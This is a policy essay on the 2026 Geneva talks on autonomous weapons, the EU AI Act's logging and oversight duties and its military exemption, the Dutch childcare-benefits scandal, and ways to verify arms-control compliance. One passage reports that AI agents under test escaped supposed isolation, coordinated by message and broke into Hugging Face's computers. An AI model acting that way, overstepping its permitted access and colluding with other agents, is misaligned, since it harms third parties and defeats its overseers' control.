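The American delegation did explain one gap, saying the group had needed more time to decide when and how states should review modified weapons. The Pentagon's own directive already requires such reviews, so the United States can't have thought them unworkable. It probably did not want an international standard by which others could judge its reviews.

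### What Russia and the United States did agree to

By 2026, Russia and the United States had also taken positions that would have been unlikely seven years earlier. Russia had once objected to references to human control, but in September 2026 it called human control an important means of ensuring compliance with the law. It added that each state should decide on the form of that control, which leaves outsiders with little to measure. The United States praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as one of the report's two main advances.

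*Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the United Nations' automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the week after the experts finished, shows that most speakers wanted to move on to negotiations. Ireland said that more conceptual discussion would "run counter to the needs of the moment". Panama proposed cutting the meetings to five days if the parties merely repeated the old mandate. The Red Cross delegate said repeatedly, in different words, that the experts' mandate was finished, and told states that the only sensible next step was to write the instrument.

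India wanted more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology. The United States asked for a mandate lasting several years, with more sessions, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations and wanted to finish them within a year. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition also called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol.

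Diplomats who took part told The Guardian, according to RBC-Ukraine, that the Russian delegation deliberately dragged out the discussions and did not act in good faith. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said afterwards that disputes over procedure had prevented any review of how states were carrying out the convention.

Russia has used procedure in this way before. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how Russia refused to confirm the rules for a meeting in November 2024 unless the other parties restricted the role of observers, so they had to meet informally. Egypt also raised a procedural issue in 2026, protesting loudly on the last day against the exclusion of several non-member countries from the talks.

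According to the same diplomats, the American delegation looked for a statement that everyone could accept. It still opposed binding rules. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch criticised an American proposal for a five-year timetable, pointing out that states had negotiated treaties in 15 months. The proposal alone doesn't show whether the United States sincerely wanted time to settle difficult legal questions or was trying to put off a treaty.

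The main disagreement in the end was over the verb "negotiate", which some delegations opposed, according to Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, gives the replacement as "develop", while the Associated Press report carried by WFTV gives it as "elaborate". A government that dislikes the idea of a treaty would take "negotiate" to suggest that the talks should end in a binding text, but it could help "elaborate" a text without promising anything.

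The verb is the same one that the parties used in 2021, but the rest of the mandate has changed:

| Year of decision | What the experts had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss the questions | One meeting in 2014 |
| 2021 | "Elaborate" possible measures | No final goal |
| 2023 | "Formulate" elements of an instrument | 2026 |
| 2026 | "Elaborate" an instrument | 2028 |

The experts must now write the instrument itself and recommend its legal form. A News reports that a binding protocol is one option. Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and the parties have indeed committed themselves to very little. Decisions still require consensus, so any party can reject the text in 2028.

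Guterres had asked for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but he leaves office without one. According to ThePrint, In den Bosch had said in March that states would realistically miss the deadline.

### What Britain, France and Germany asked for

RBC-Ukraine, citing the Guardian, reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye opposed a binding law and preferred a voluntary agreement. The same account says that unnamed European countries and NATO members supported a new protocol or were ready to do so.

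The three governments' own statements in September were less definite. France said the next mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations of a future instrument", but that it would also work on one that everybody could accept. Germany looked forward to more work on a "meaningful instrument" and did not mention its legal form. Britain wanted a mandate with broad support that would build on the report, and did not use the word "negotiate".

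None of them rejected a binding treaty, and none asked for one. They may have taken a firmer line behind closed doors in November, so their public statements do not disprove The Guardian's account. The statements do show that France was more open to negotiations than Britain, which is obscured by listing all three together. Türkiye's opposition is much clearer. It said that the work should neither serve as a step towards a legally binding instrument nor form the basis of one.

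### Why the counts of supporters differ

Campaigners, diplomats and journalists have given very different figures for support, partly because they were counting different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 42 | States that said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate |
| 47 | States behind a similar joint statement by Brazil in September 2026 |
| 76 | States ready to negotiate, 70 of them CCW parties |
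| Over 100 | States that pressed for new law in November 2026, according to The Guardian |
| "Nearly 130" | All 128 parties, which accepted the September report |
| 163 | States that supported a resolution in a General Assembly committee |

The figure of 42 comes from Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, including 66 parties, and by early September its total had reached 76. This count is the best measure of support for a treaty under the CCW, because these states had said they were ready to start from the experts' text. Seventy parties are 55 per cent of the membership, but a majority counts for little because the CCW decides by consensus.

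According to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), "nearly 130" countries agreed on the September report. That total includes Russia, which opposes any treaty, so it doesn't measure support for one.

The largest figure, 163 states, is easy to misread. It comes from the Red Cross, which describes the General Assembly committee's resolution of October 2026 as a call by that many states to negotiate an instrument. Many of the Assembly's 193 members have never joined the CCW, and a government risks little by voting there because the resolution is not binding. Some governments that support such a call in New York are much more cautious about the mandate in Geneva.

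### Resolutions, summits and declarations

The General Assembly took up autonomous weapons because the Geneva talks were slow. It adopted its first resolution on them in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. A year later it voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations in New York. These took place in May 2025 and gave countries outside the CCW a chance to speak. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution, but in 2025 it voted against that year's resolutions on autonomous weapons, military AI and nuclear command.

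The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover much more than weapons, including planning software and logistics. Their declarations are voluntary, and the major powers have backed away from them. The United States and China both endorsed the statement from the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. At the Seoul summit in 2024, the United States endorsed the statement but China did not. Both refused at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries present signed.

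Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* gives one commentator's explanation of why the two countries declined. He thinks Washington wants to avoid obligations and prefers to make rules within its alliances, while Beijing doubts the value of vague principles such as "responsible use". His view of American motives is speculative and clearly hostile. The complaint about vagueness is reasonable, since a government could sign such a principle without changing anything.

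In 2023 the United States issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. Endorsing states made a political commitment to keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command, to test it, and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. China and Russia have not joined. The declaration does not require states to report, so it depends on each government's willingness to supervise itself.

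The United States and China, the two largest military powers, have also begun to discuss autonomous weapons directly. At the Geneva conference, the American delegation said that human control over these weapons had come up when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the Asia-Pacific summit that month. If the two presidents agreed on anything specific, they have not published it. A private understanding could still help to calm a crisis between the two countries, but it would not help a third country in a conflict with either.

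### Is existing law enough?

Russia argues that humanitarian law already covers weapons with AI and that nobody has given a convincing reason for additional bans. It claims that autonomous weapons can have large humanitarian advantages. Some delegates in November also thought the existing rules were sufficient.

The strongest part of this position is that the basic duties do not depend on technology. A commander who sends an autonomous drone into a crowded market already breaks the law, and a new treaty would not make the act more illegal. Russia's own conduct in Ukraine also shows that enforcement is often the harder problem, since a state that ignores the present rules may ignore new ones too.

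Austria replies that general rules leave room for "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The September talks support this. The experts spent a night arguing over whether to mention predictability, which they would have had no reason to do if existing law were clear on how these weapons must behave. New Zealand adds that a treaty would give all its members the same obligations. That would help an army that wants to act carefully but doesn't know what its allies consider acceptable.

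A treaty might not make the rules clearer, though. If states agree on phrases such as "control and human judgement", each can interpret them much as it interprets humanitarian law now. The Red Cross said that the report restates general rules but lacks the operational guidance that developers and users of these weapons need.

The dispute is also partly about values, so clarification alone will not settle it. People who want only to apply the present rules to new machines might be satisfied with a good manual and careful legal reviews. Those who think no machine should select a human being as a target need new law, because the present rules permit killing enemy soldiers and do not require a person to choose each one.

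### A treaty without the main military powers

Campaigners have wanted a separate treaty outside the CCW since at least 2021, when Watson's *Kein klares Mandat für Verhandlungen über Ächtung von «Killerroboter»* reported their interest in one. Countries in the CCW had earlier failed to agree a ban on landmines, so Canada invited willing countries to negotiate one elsewhere, and the resulting treaty opened for signature in 1997. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions. It held the first conference in February 2007, and the participants agreed the text 15 months later.

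A treaty among willing states could be far stricter than anything Russia or the United States would accept in Geneva. It could ban autonomous weapons that target people and require the traceability that the September report lacks. It might also influence countries that don't join, by making the weapons less respectable and harder to finance. Stop Killer Robots was already lobbying investors during the experts' last session, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, which lists an event on the subject on 2 September.

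Diplomats quoted by Watson objected that a ban achieves little if the countries that make the weapons do not join. Singapore also said in September that a premature treaty without the most capable states would "hardly be considered effective". Even South Africa, which strongly supports negotiations, warned against moving them out of the CCW because it wants countries with different security interests to remain in one forum.

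The landmine treaty supports both sides of this argument. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet the international trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared, and many governments destroyed their stocks. But several European members, including Poland and Finland, recently withdrew because they feared a Russian attack. Their withdrawal illustrates the realist's objection to Leo XIV, that countries find it hard to keep to a ban when war seems close and a hostile neighbour ignores it.

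Autonomous weapons would be harder to ban than mines. Most armies could give up mines without much loss, while some officials believe that autonomy will decide future wars. Treaty members would also have trouble checking one another's compliance, because a change in a drone's software is much harder to recognise than a mine.

There are two routes between requiring consensus and negotiating a treaty only among willing states. The first, which Panama mentioned, is Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties can have the UN call a conference on a new protocol. A majority is 65 of the 128 parties, and 70 have already said they are ready to negotiate. This would start the negotiations, but under the convention's usual practice the conference would still adopt its text by consensus.

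The General Assembly can adopt a treaty text by vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in April 2013, days after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus on it. China abstained in that vote but joined the treaty in 2020, while Russia has never signed it. No state could veto a vote on autonomous weapons, and sceptical governments might later join a treaty adopted that way, but the vote could not oblige them to.

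## The EU AI Act: monitoring civilian AI while exempting the military

The traceability that diplomats dropped from the Geneva report in September 2026 is already part of European law, but only for civilian AI. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. These include software for hiring, policing, border control and public benefits, as well as safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. Makers and users of these systems will have to keep records, put trained people in charge and report serious harm to a public authority. In July 2026, an amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed most of these duties. The AI Act entirely exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national-security purposes.

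### How the duties apply to a fraud-scoring system

Suppose a benefits agency buys software that gives each claim a fraud score and sends the 1,000 highest-scoring claims to human investigators every month. The company that built it is the *provider*, and the agency is the *deployer*, the Act's term for anyone who uses an AI system professionally, including public authorities. The Act classifies software as high-risk if authorities use it to judge who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them, which probably covers a fraud score. The Act exempts some tools that only prepare a decision by a person, but never those that profile individuals.

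Article 12 requires the software to record events automatically throughout its life, so that the provider and the agency can monitor it and notice when it becomes risky. For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, the article lists the minimum contents of the logs, including the times of each use and the identity of the people who verified a match. There is no such list for benefits software. A provider could therefore probably comply by logging each score and the data behind it, without logging the details that would show whether an investigator used judgement, such as how long she looked at a claim or whether she disagreed with the software.

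According to the law firm Steptoe, the agency has to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Six months is short for benefits work, where a repayment demand may arrive a year or more after the software flagged the claim.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the software so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The article also names automation bias and requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware" of it. European Union rules require the agency to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Omnibus weakened a separate duty to train staff who work with AI. Employers must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular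 level.

Some faults can be detected only by comparing many claims. Suppose two groups of 50,000 claimants cheat equally often, but the software flags 800 people from the first group and 200 from the second. Investigators find fraud in one in ten of the flagged cases from each group, so they record 80 frauds in the first and 20 in the second. If the provider retrains the software on those results, it will learn to treat the first group as four times as likely to cheat. An investigator who opens one file at a time cannot see this error, but an analyst can find it in the logs if the agency knows which group each claimant belongs to.

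The Omnibus makes that analysis easier by letting agencies, as well as providers, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but it doesn't require agencies to check for bias.

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after the sale, collecting and analysing data on its performance throughout its life under a written plan. The agency must also monitor the system in use. If the agency has reason to think the system is putting people's health, safety or rights at risk, Article 26 requires it to inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

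Discrimination against the first group could also be a "serious incident", because the definition includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 73, the provider would have to report it to the national authority within 15 days of the provider or the agency becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that harms people in several countries. The provider then investigates, but must tell the authorities before altering the software in a way that could hide the cause. The authorities have seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

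The Commission's draft guidance suggests it wants companies to report a broad range of incidents, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. However, the reporting deadline starts only when someone becomes aware of the problem. A death is hard to miss, but an agency that never compares the two groups may never learn that it has anything to report.

### When the duties begin

| System | Date |
|---|---|
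| New software for benefits, hiring, policing and similar uses | 2 December 2027 |
| New products with high-risk AI, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

The original dates for new systems were August 2026 and August 2027. European Union lawmakers said they delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time, which had made the burden on companies "heavier than expected".

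A public agency that starts using fraud-scoring software in November 2027 would have until August 2030 to comply. But a private company that starts using a hiring tool the same month might never have to comply, as long as nobody significantly redesigns the tool.

The Omnibus postpones the chapter that defines high-risk systems, but the duties to monitor systems after sale and report incidents are in a different chapter, which has applied since August 2026. In practice, those duties are probably delayed too, because they cover only high-risk systems and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk do not yet apply. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is not due until 2 September 2027.

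The rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, follow a different timetable. Developers have had to document these models since August 2025, and those with the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing models and fining developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

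The Omnibus also empowers the Commission's AI Office to supervise most finished systems whose provider built the underlying model. Its officials can enter the provider's premises, copy records and question staff. They can order the provider to preserve data, which could save logs that it would otherwise delete after six months.

### Why armies are exempt

Article 2 excludes AI systems from the Act if they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Recital 24, in the Act's opening statement of reasons, gives two main grounds. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state, and military activity is subject to public international law, which lawmakers considered a more appropriate framework.

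The exemption depends on what a system is for. Italy's Carabinieri belong to the armed forces but also do ordinary police work. Software they use to investigate burglaries falls under the Act, but the same software is exempt when they use it on a combat mission. If an army lends a military surveillance system to a city's police for a week, the police must ensure it complies. A provider that sells one system for both military and civilian use must also comply, though the army's own use remains exempt.

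A police force and an intelligence service hunting the same bomber are harder to classify. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, national security, which is exempt, is difficult to separate from public security, which is not. A government might be tempted to choose the label that brings less scrutiny. The commentary adds that other laws or a future court ruling could narrow the exemption.

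Dual-use AI makes such cases common. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, argue that the gap between civilian and military uses is unusually small for modern AI. They would regulate military systems by what the systems do, with extra oversight for any that needs machine learning to function, brings risks specific to AI and contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if it only advises a person. These criteria would cover the targeting software used in Gaza and Iran.

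### One model, three customers

Suppose a developer builds three tools on its own general-purpose model after the new dates have passed. A company uses the first to rank job applicants, a police force uses the second to judge how reliable evidence is, and an army uses the third to propose targets.

| Duty under the Act | Company | Police | Army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer documents the underlying model | Yes | Yes | Yes, because civilians can buy it too |
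| Tool keeps automatic logs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Customer assigns trained overseers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Developer monitors the tool after sale | Yes | Yes, without sensitive operational data | No |
| Developer reports serious incidents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tool appears in an EU register | Yes | In a section closed to the public | No |

Under the Act, the AI Office would supervise the developer's first two tools, and national authorities would supervise the company and the police as users, but nobody would supervise the army.

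The Commission would learn something about the model's general abilities and weaknesses from its documentation, but nothing about how the army uses it. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover a separate model that the developer trained only for the army, because Article 2 exempts "AI systems" and does not mention models. A court would probably extend the exemption to such a model, since the same reasons apply.

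The company's duties also depend on what it does with the model. It would have few duties if it used the model only to draft advertisements, but it would become the provider of a high-risk system if it turned a general chatbot into a tool for rejecting job applicants. In such cases, the Omnibus requires the original developer to help with documents and technical access, unless the developer has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. For the army, the main outside limit besides the law of war and national rules might be the developer's contract, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that such limits are hard to enforce.

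### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many to repay years of childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a self-learning program to choose which claims officials should check, and one of the program's risk factors was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no explanation of why a claim had a high risk score. A person reviewed each selected claim, so there was formal human oversight, but the reviewer could not judge whether the score was justified.

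The AI Act would have helped with parts of this. It would have required the authority to give reviewers enough information to interpret the score and to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Logs could have shown which groups the program selected most often.

However, the software did not set the penalties. Officials often demanded the full benefit back over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this until October 2019. Some of the worst cases came from group investigations that did not depend on the software. These people would have faced the same ruinous demands even if the software had been better monitored.

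Officials sometimes had the information they needed but did not act on it. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo concluding that the authority had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. When parents later asked for their files, officials gave some of them pages that were almost entirely blacked out. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk AI, but no general right to see the logs.

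The authority also kept a secret register of about 270,000 suspected fraudsters, many of whom had done nothing wrong. Records can therefore do harm if an agency keeps them mainly on the public and few outsiders can check them.

The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the data-protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for how it had used nationality data and €3.7 million for the register, but prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation. Those who exposed the scandal, including journalists, members of parliament and the data-protection authority, were all outside the tax authority. This supports Leo XIV's request for independent supervision more than it supports putting a person beside the software.

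### Can people correct the software?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. He concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they often follow the software's bad advice and are often wrong when they overrule it. Requiring oversight can make matters worse by reassuring the public about a faulty system and shifting the blame to front-line staff. Green proposed requiring an agency to justify using the software at all, with evidence that its form of oversight works, before submitting the plan to public review.

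Article 14 does not require a provider to show by experiment that overseers catch mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examined its clause on automation bias and found that the Act divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between providers and deployers. They also expect the duty to enable awareness of this bias to be hard to enforce. A provider could display an on-screen warning about over-reliance and claim to have complied, and an inspector would struggle to prove that the warning had no effect.

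*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a later study by the European Commission's own Joint Research Centre, found evidence that supports Green. In its experiment, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one, and the fair one led to less biased choices, so fixing the software did more good than asking people to correct it. The participants' own prejudices still affected the results.

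Some evidence is more encouraging. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants soon after the benefits scandal. There was no sign that people trusted an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. In an earlier experiment with other participants, people were more willing to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from a person or a machine. The civil servants did not show this bias, possibly because the scandal had made them careful.

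Amsterdam's experience suggests that monitoring can work if someone is prepared to act on it. MIT Technology Review's *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city built a program to pick out welfare applications for closer checks. The first version was biased against migrants. Developers corrected this, but when the city tried the new version on real applications, it wrongly flagged more women and Dutch nationals. Officials found this bias by comparing results between groups, as the agency with the fraud scores would have to do, and ended the pilot in 2023.

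Investigators can also use records to explain an accident that nobody understood at the time. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates such systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Investigators could work this out only because records of the agents' activity survived. But OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents only a week after it ended, so the records did not help stop it.

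### The objection about cost

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the EU to postpone the Act's main duties for two years. They argued that its rules were unclear and overlapped with others, and that this put European firms at a disadvantage. Their request for more time was fair, since companies can hardly build to technical standards that are still being written. The Omnibus granted much of what they wanted by simplifying paperwork for smaller firms and delaying the rules for most high-risk uses by 16 months.

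The costs are less alarming for a single product. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4 per cent, to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification would add up to €7,500 more. These estimates predate any attempt to comply and leave out much of the cost of setting up a company's internal controls, which burdens small firms most.

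The Commission's estimate for human oversight, €5,000 to €8,000 a year, looks too low. If a trained official's time costs €40 an hour, €8,000 pays for 200 hours, or one minute for each of the 12,000 claims that the imagined fraud software flags in a year. The agency would pay investigators to examine those claims anyway, so the real time would be longer. But an agency that bought the software to save on staff would have little reason to pay for a proper check of the score as well.

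Critics of the delay answer that it shifts the burden to people whom faulty software misjudges in the meantime. Data-protection law already gives these people some protection by limiting fully automated decisions. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A claimant could use the same argument against a fraud score, but she would first have to find out that the score existed.

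### The objection about the exemption

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, criticised the Act's national-security exemption in *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). EDRi feared that governments would use the exemption to avoid the Act's limits, for example on surveillance. For military AI, Human Rights Watch wants states to stop using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until they have guarantees in place, including meaningful human control and traceability.

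The contrast is hard to defend on moral grounds. If a European army used AI to score people as suspected militants, as Israel reportedly did with Lavender in Gaza, the AI Act would not require it to log the scores or train the officers who approved them. The Act would require both of an agency that used AI to score the same people for benefit fraud.

Defenders of the exemption can rightly point out that member states never gave the EU general power over national security, and would probably have rejected an Act that claimed it. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also leaves out national defence. Their other argument, that international law is the better framework for armies, is weaker because the law of war limits what soldiers may attack but does not require automatic logs or reports to a regulator.

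Some of the civilian duties would also make little sense in combat. A provider must report within 10 days if its system may have caused a death, but armies use targeting software partly to kill. Reports to a civilian office could also reveal a weapon's weaknesses to the enemy. A military version would need to cover a narrower set of events, such as strikes on protected buildings or on people the software had misidentified, and its inspectors would need security clearances. It would still be a large change from current practice, since the Pentagon has yet to publish its Minab investigation.

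National governments could require monitoring of military AI without new EU powers, since the exemption leaves them free to regulate their own forces. This might also be fairly cheap, because a developer that sells to hospitals and police forces will already have built automatic logs into its products by 2028. A defence ministry could insist that the logs stay switched on, and a parliament would then have to decide who outside the ministry may read them.

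## Proposals for checking compliance between states

A parliament can use its army's logs to hold officers to account, but a rival government has no reason to trust records it cannot check. Inspectors who count a state's drones still can't tell how many choose their own targets, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same machine with different software. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, the physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) considered a weapon that already finds, tracks and ranks targets but waits for a person to approve the attack. Making it fully autonomous could require only a software switch.

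A ban on all armed vehicles without a crew would be much easier to check than a ban on autonomous weapons alone, since inspectors would only have to look for a seat, but armies that depend on remotely piloted drones would be unlikely to accept it. Inspecting the software would not be enough. Gubrud and Altmann thought it "virtually impossible" to prove that a program contains no autonomous option, and an army could replace the program after the inspectors left. They expected large weapons programmes to be detected during development, because powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing. That is a fair assumption in peacetime, but Russia and Ukraine can test such weapons in combat, among thousands of piloted drones that look the same.

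Some treaties work without inspections. States have generally respected the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, although neither ban includes a way to check compliance. But nobody expected those weapons to decide a war, so cheating offered little reward.

### Why states keep inspectors out

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals pay for arms races when a treaty could give them the same balance of power at a lower cost. They argue that the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state could let in enough inspectors to prove its honesty. But inspectors checking a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it, so inspections strict enough to reassure one side may leave the other too exposed.

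Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. If future gains count almost as much as present ones, the first state will keep a deal when

(λ + (1 − λ)τ)S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the cheater can lose if the deal collapses, G is the gain from having the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying. With invented values of S = 20, G = 100 and k = 1, a deal holds at λ = 0.1 if τ is at least 39 per cent. If λ doubles to 0.2, τ must be at least 94 per cent. An army that can arm itself by updating software has a high λ. In the model, a successful effort also becomes visible at once, which is too optimistic for software.

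Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in three periods. In the 1990s, inspectors in Iraq needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to an office that both concealed weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to these sites, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt.

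Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They did not agree on limits for armies or air forces. Checking such limits would have required inspections, which Britain refused partly because they would have shown how few weapons it had.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles succeeded after negotiators narrowed the inspections. The United States had first proposed visits to any missile site at any time, then realised it could not accept such visits itself. The final arrangement included a sensor at a missile factory that could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

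These cases show that the trade-off stopped some agreements, but not that it explains most failures. Domestic politics may also matter. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

For autonomous weapons, the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting military secrets looks severe. An inspector who could read a drone's targeting code would learn what it attacks and how to fool it. That information would have helped the defenders of Zaporizhzhia, who had to guess how to confuse Russian drones. No sensor can detect from outside whether a weapon is autonomous, whereas a radiation detector could distinguish two similar Soviet missiles by the neutrons from their warheads.

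### Weapons reviews and incident agreements

Two modest proposals avoid this problem because they don't require foreign inspectors. One is to improve the legal reviews that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires before a state adopts a new weapon. A competent review could stop an army from fielding a drone that can't distinguish a bus from a troop carrier. But each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the results, so its rivals can't use this process to find out whether it is hiding a weapon or neglecting its reviews.

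Even an honest review can miss faults. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a system tested only in temperate Europe may perform badly in the tropics, even if its developers trained it on images from both. Repeatedly adjusting the system for one setting can make it worse in others, and its opaque software makes the decline hard to notice. While the Geneva talks were still informal, Boulanin argued in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* that states should cooperate more on reviews because the tests are expensive and technically demanding. Two rivals could share a test method without sharing their results, although sharing the method would not show whether either had used it.

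The other proposal is an agreement on handling incidents, modelled on the accord that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of dangerous encounters at sea. The accord barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and required them to signal their intentions when ships were close together. The two navies reported incidents through their attachés and met every year to discuss them. The accord did not limit the number of ships or provide for inspections.

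Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an agreement on autonomous vehicles in *AI and International Stability* (2021). It might require a drone boat to keep its distance from foreign warships, and its owner to telephone the other side within an hour if the boat broke the rules. The other side could see whether the boat came too close, but not whether it had malfunctioned or followed orders, so a government could disguise a deliberate attack as an accident.

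Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add that AI makes honest explanations of failures less convincing. A navy can explain that a rudder broke and show the repair, but it may be unable to explain why a model fired or to promise that it won't do so again. Fujimoto and Benz therefore want states to set up ways of communicating about such failures before they deploy autonomous weapons.

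### A sealed record of each strike

Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking after a strike whether a person had ordered it, instead of searching for hidden software. When an operator ordered an attack, the army would save the video and data on the operator's screen, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. It would also save codes for the operator and the responsible commander, who might each carry a physical key needed to operate the weapon.

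The army would keep the record itself. A device would calculate a short code, called a *hash*, from the record and store it with the time of the command. The device is called a "glass box" because anyone may examine its design. The same record always produces the same hash, and any change to the record produces a different one. Inspectors would collect the hashes regularly without seeing the records. If someone later questioned a strike, the army would hand over its record, and the inspectors would check whether it produced the hash they had collected.

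Their design seals each record separately. A chain is stronger because each hash depends on both the new record and the previous hash. In a toy version that can be worked out by hand, each entry is a number made of the time followed by 1 for a truck, 2 for a radar or 3 for a building. The previous hash is added to this number, the total is squared, and the last four digits become the new hash.

Suppose an army strikes a truck at 06:10, a building at 09:42 and another truck at 14:05. It records each strike as the time followed by a digit for the target, 1 for a truck and 3 for a building. The first entry is 6101, and the last four digits of its square, 37,222,201, give the hash 2201. The second entry is 9423. Adding the first hash makes 11,624, whose square ends in 7376, so that is the second hash. The third entry is 14051. Adding 7376 makes 21,427, whose square ends in 6329. The army gives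 each hash to an inspector after each strike. A week later the building turns out to have been a clinic, and someone changes the target in the second entry to a radar.

| Strike | Original entry | Hash the inspector holds | Entry after the change | Hash recalculated from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:10 | Truck (6101) | 2201 | Truck (6101) | 2201 |
| 09:42 | Building (9423) | 7376 | Radar (9422) | 4129 |
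| 14:05 | Truck (14051) | 6329 | Truck (14051) | 2400 |

The second and third hashes no longer match, although nobody touched the third entry, so the inspector would notice the change even if he held only the last hash. Deleting the second entry would also expose the army, because the final hash would become 7504. An officer could cheat this toy rule by finding another number that gives the same result, but that is practically impossible with a modern hash function.

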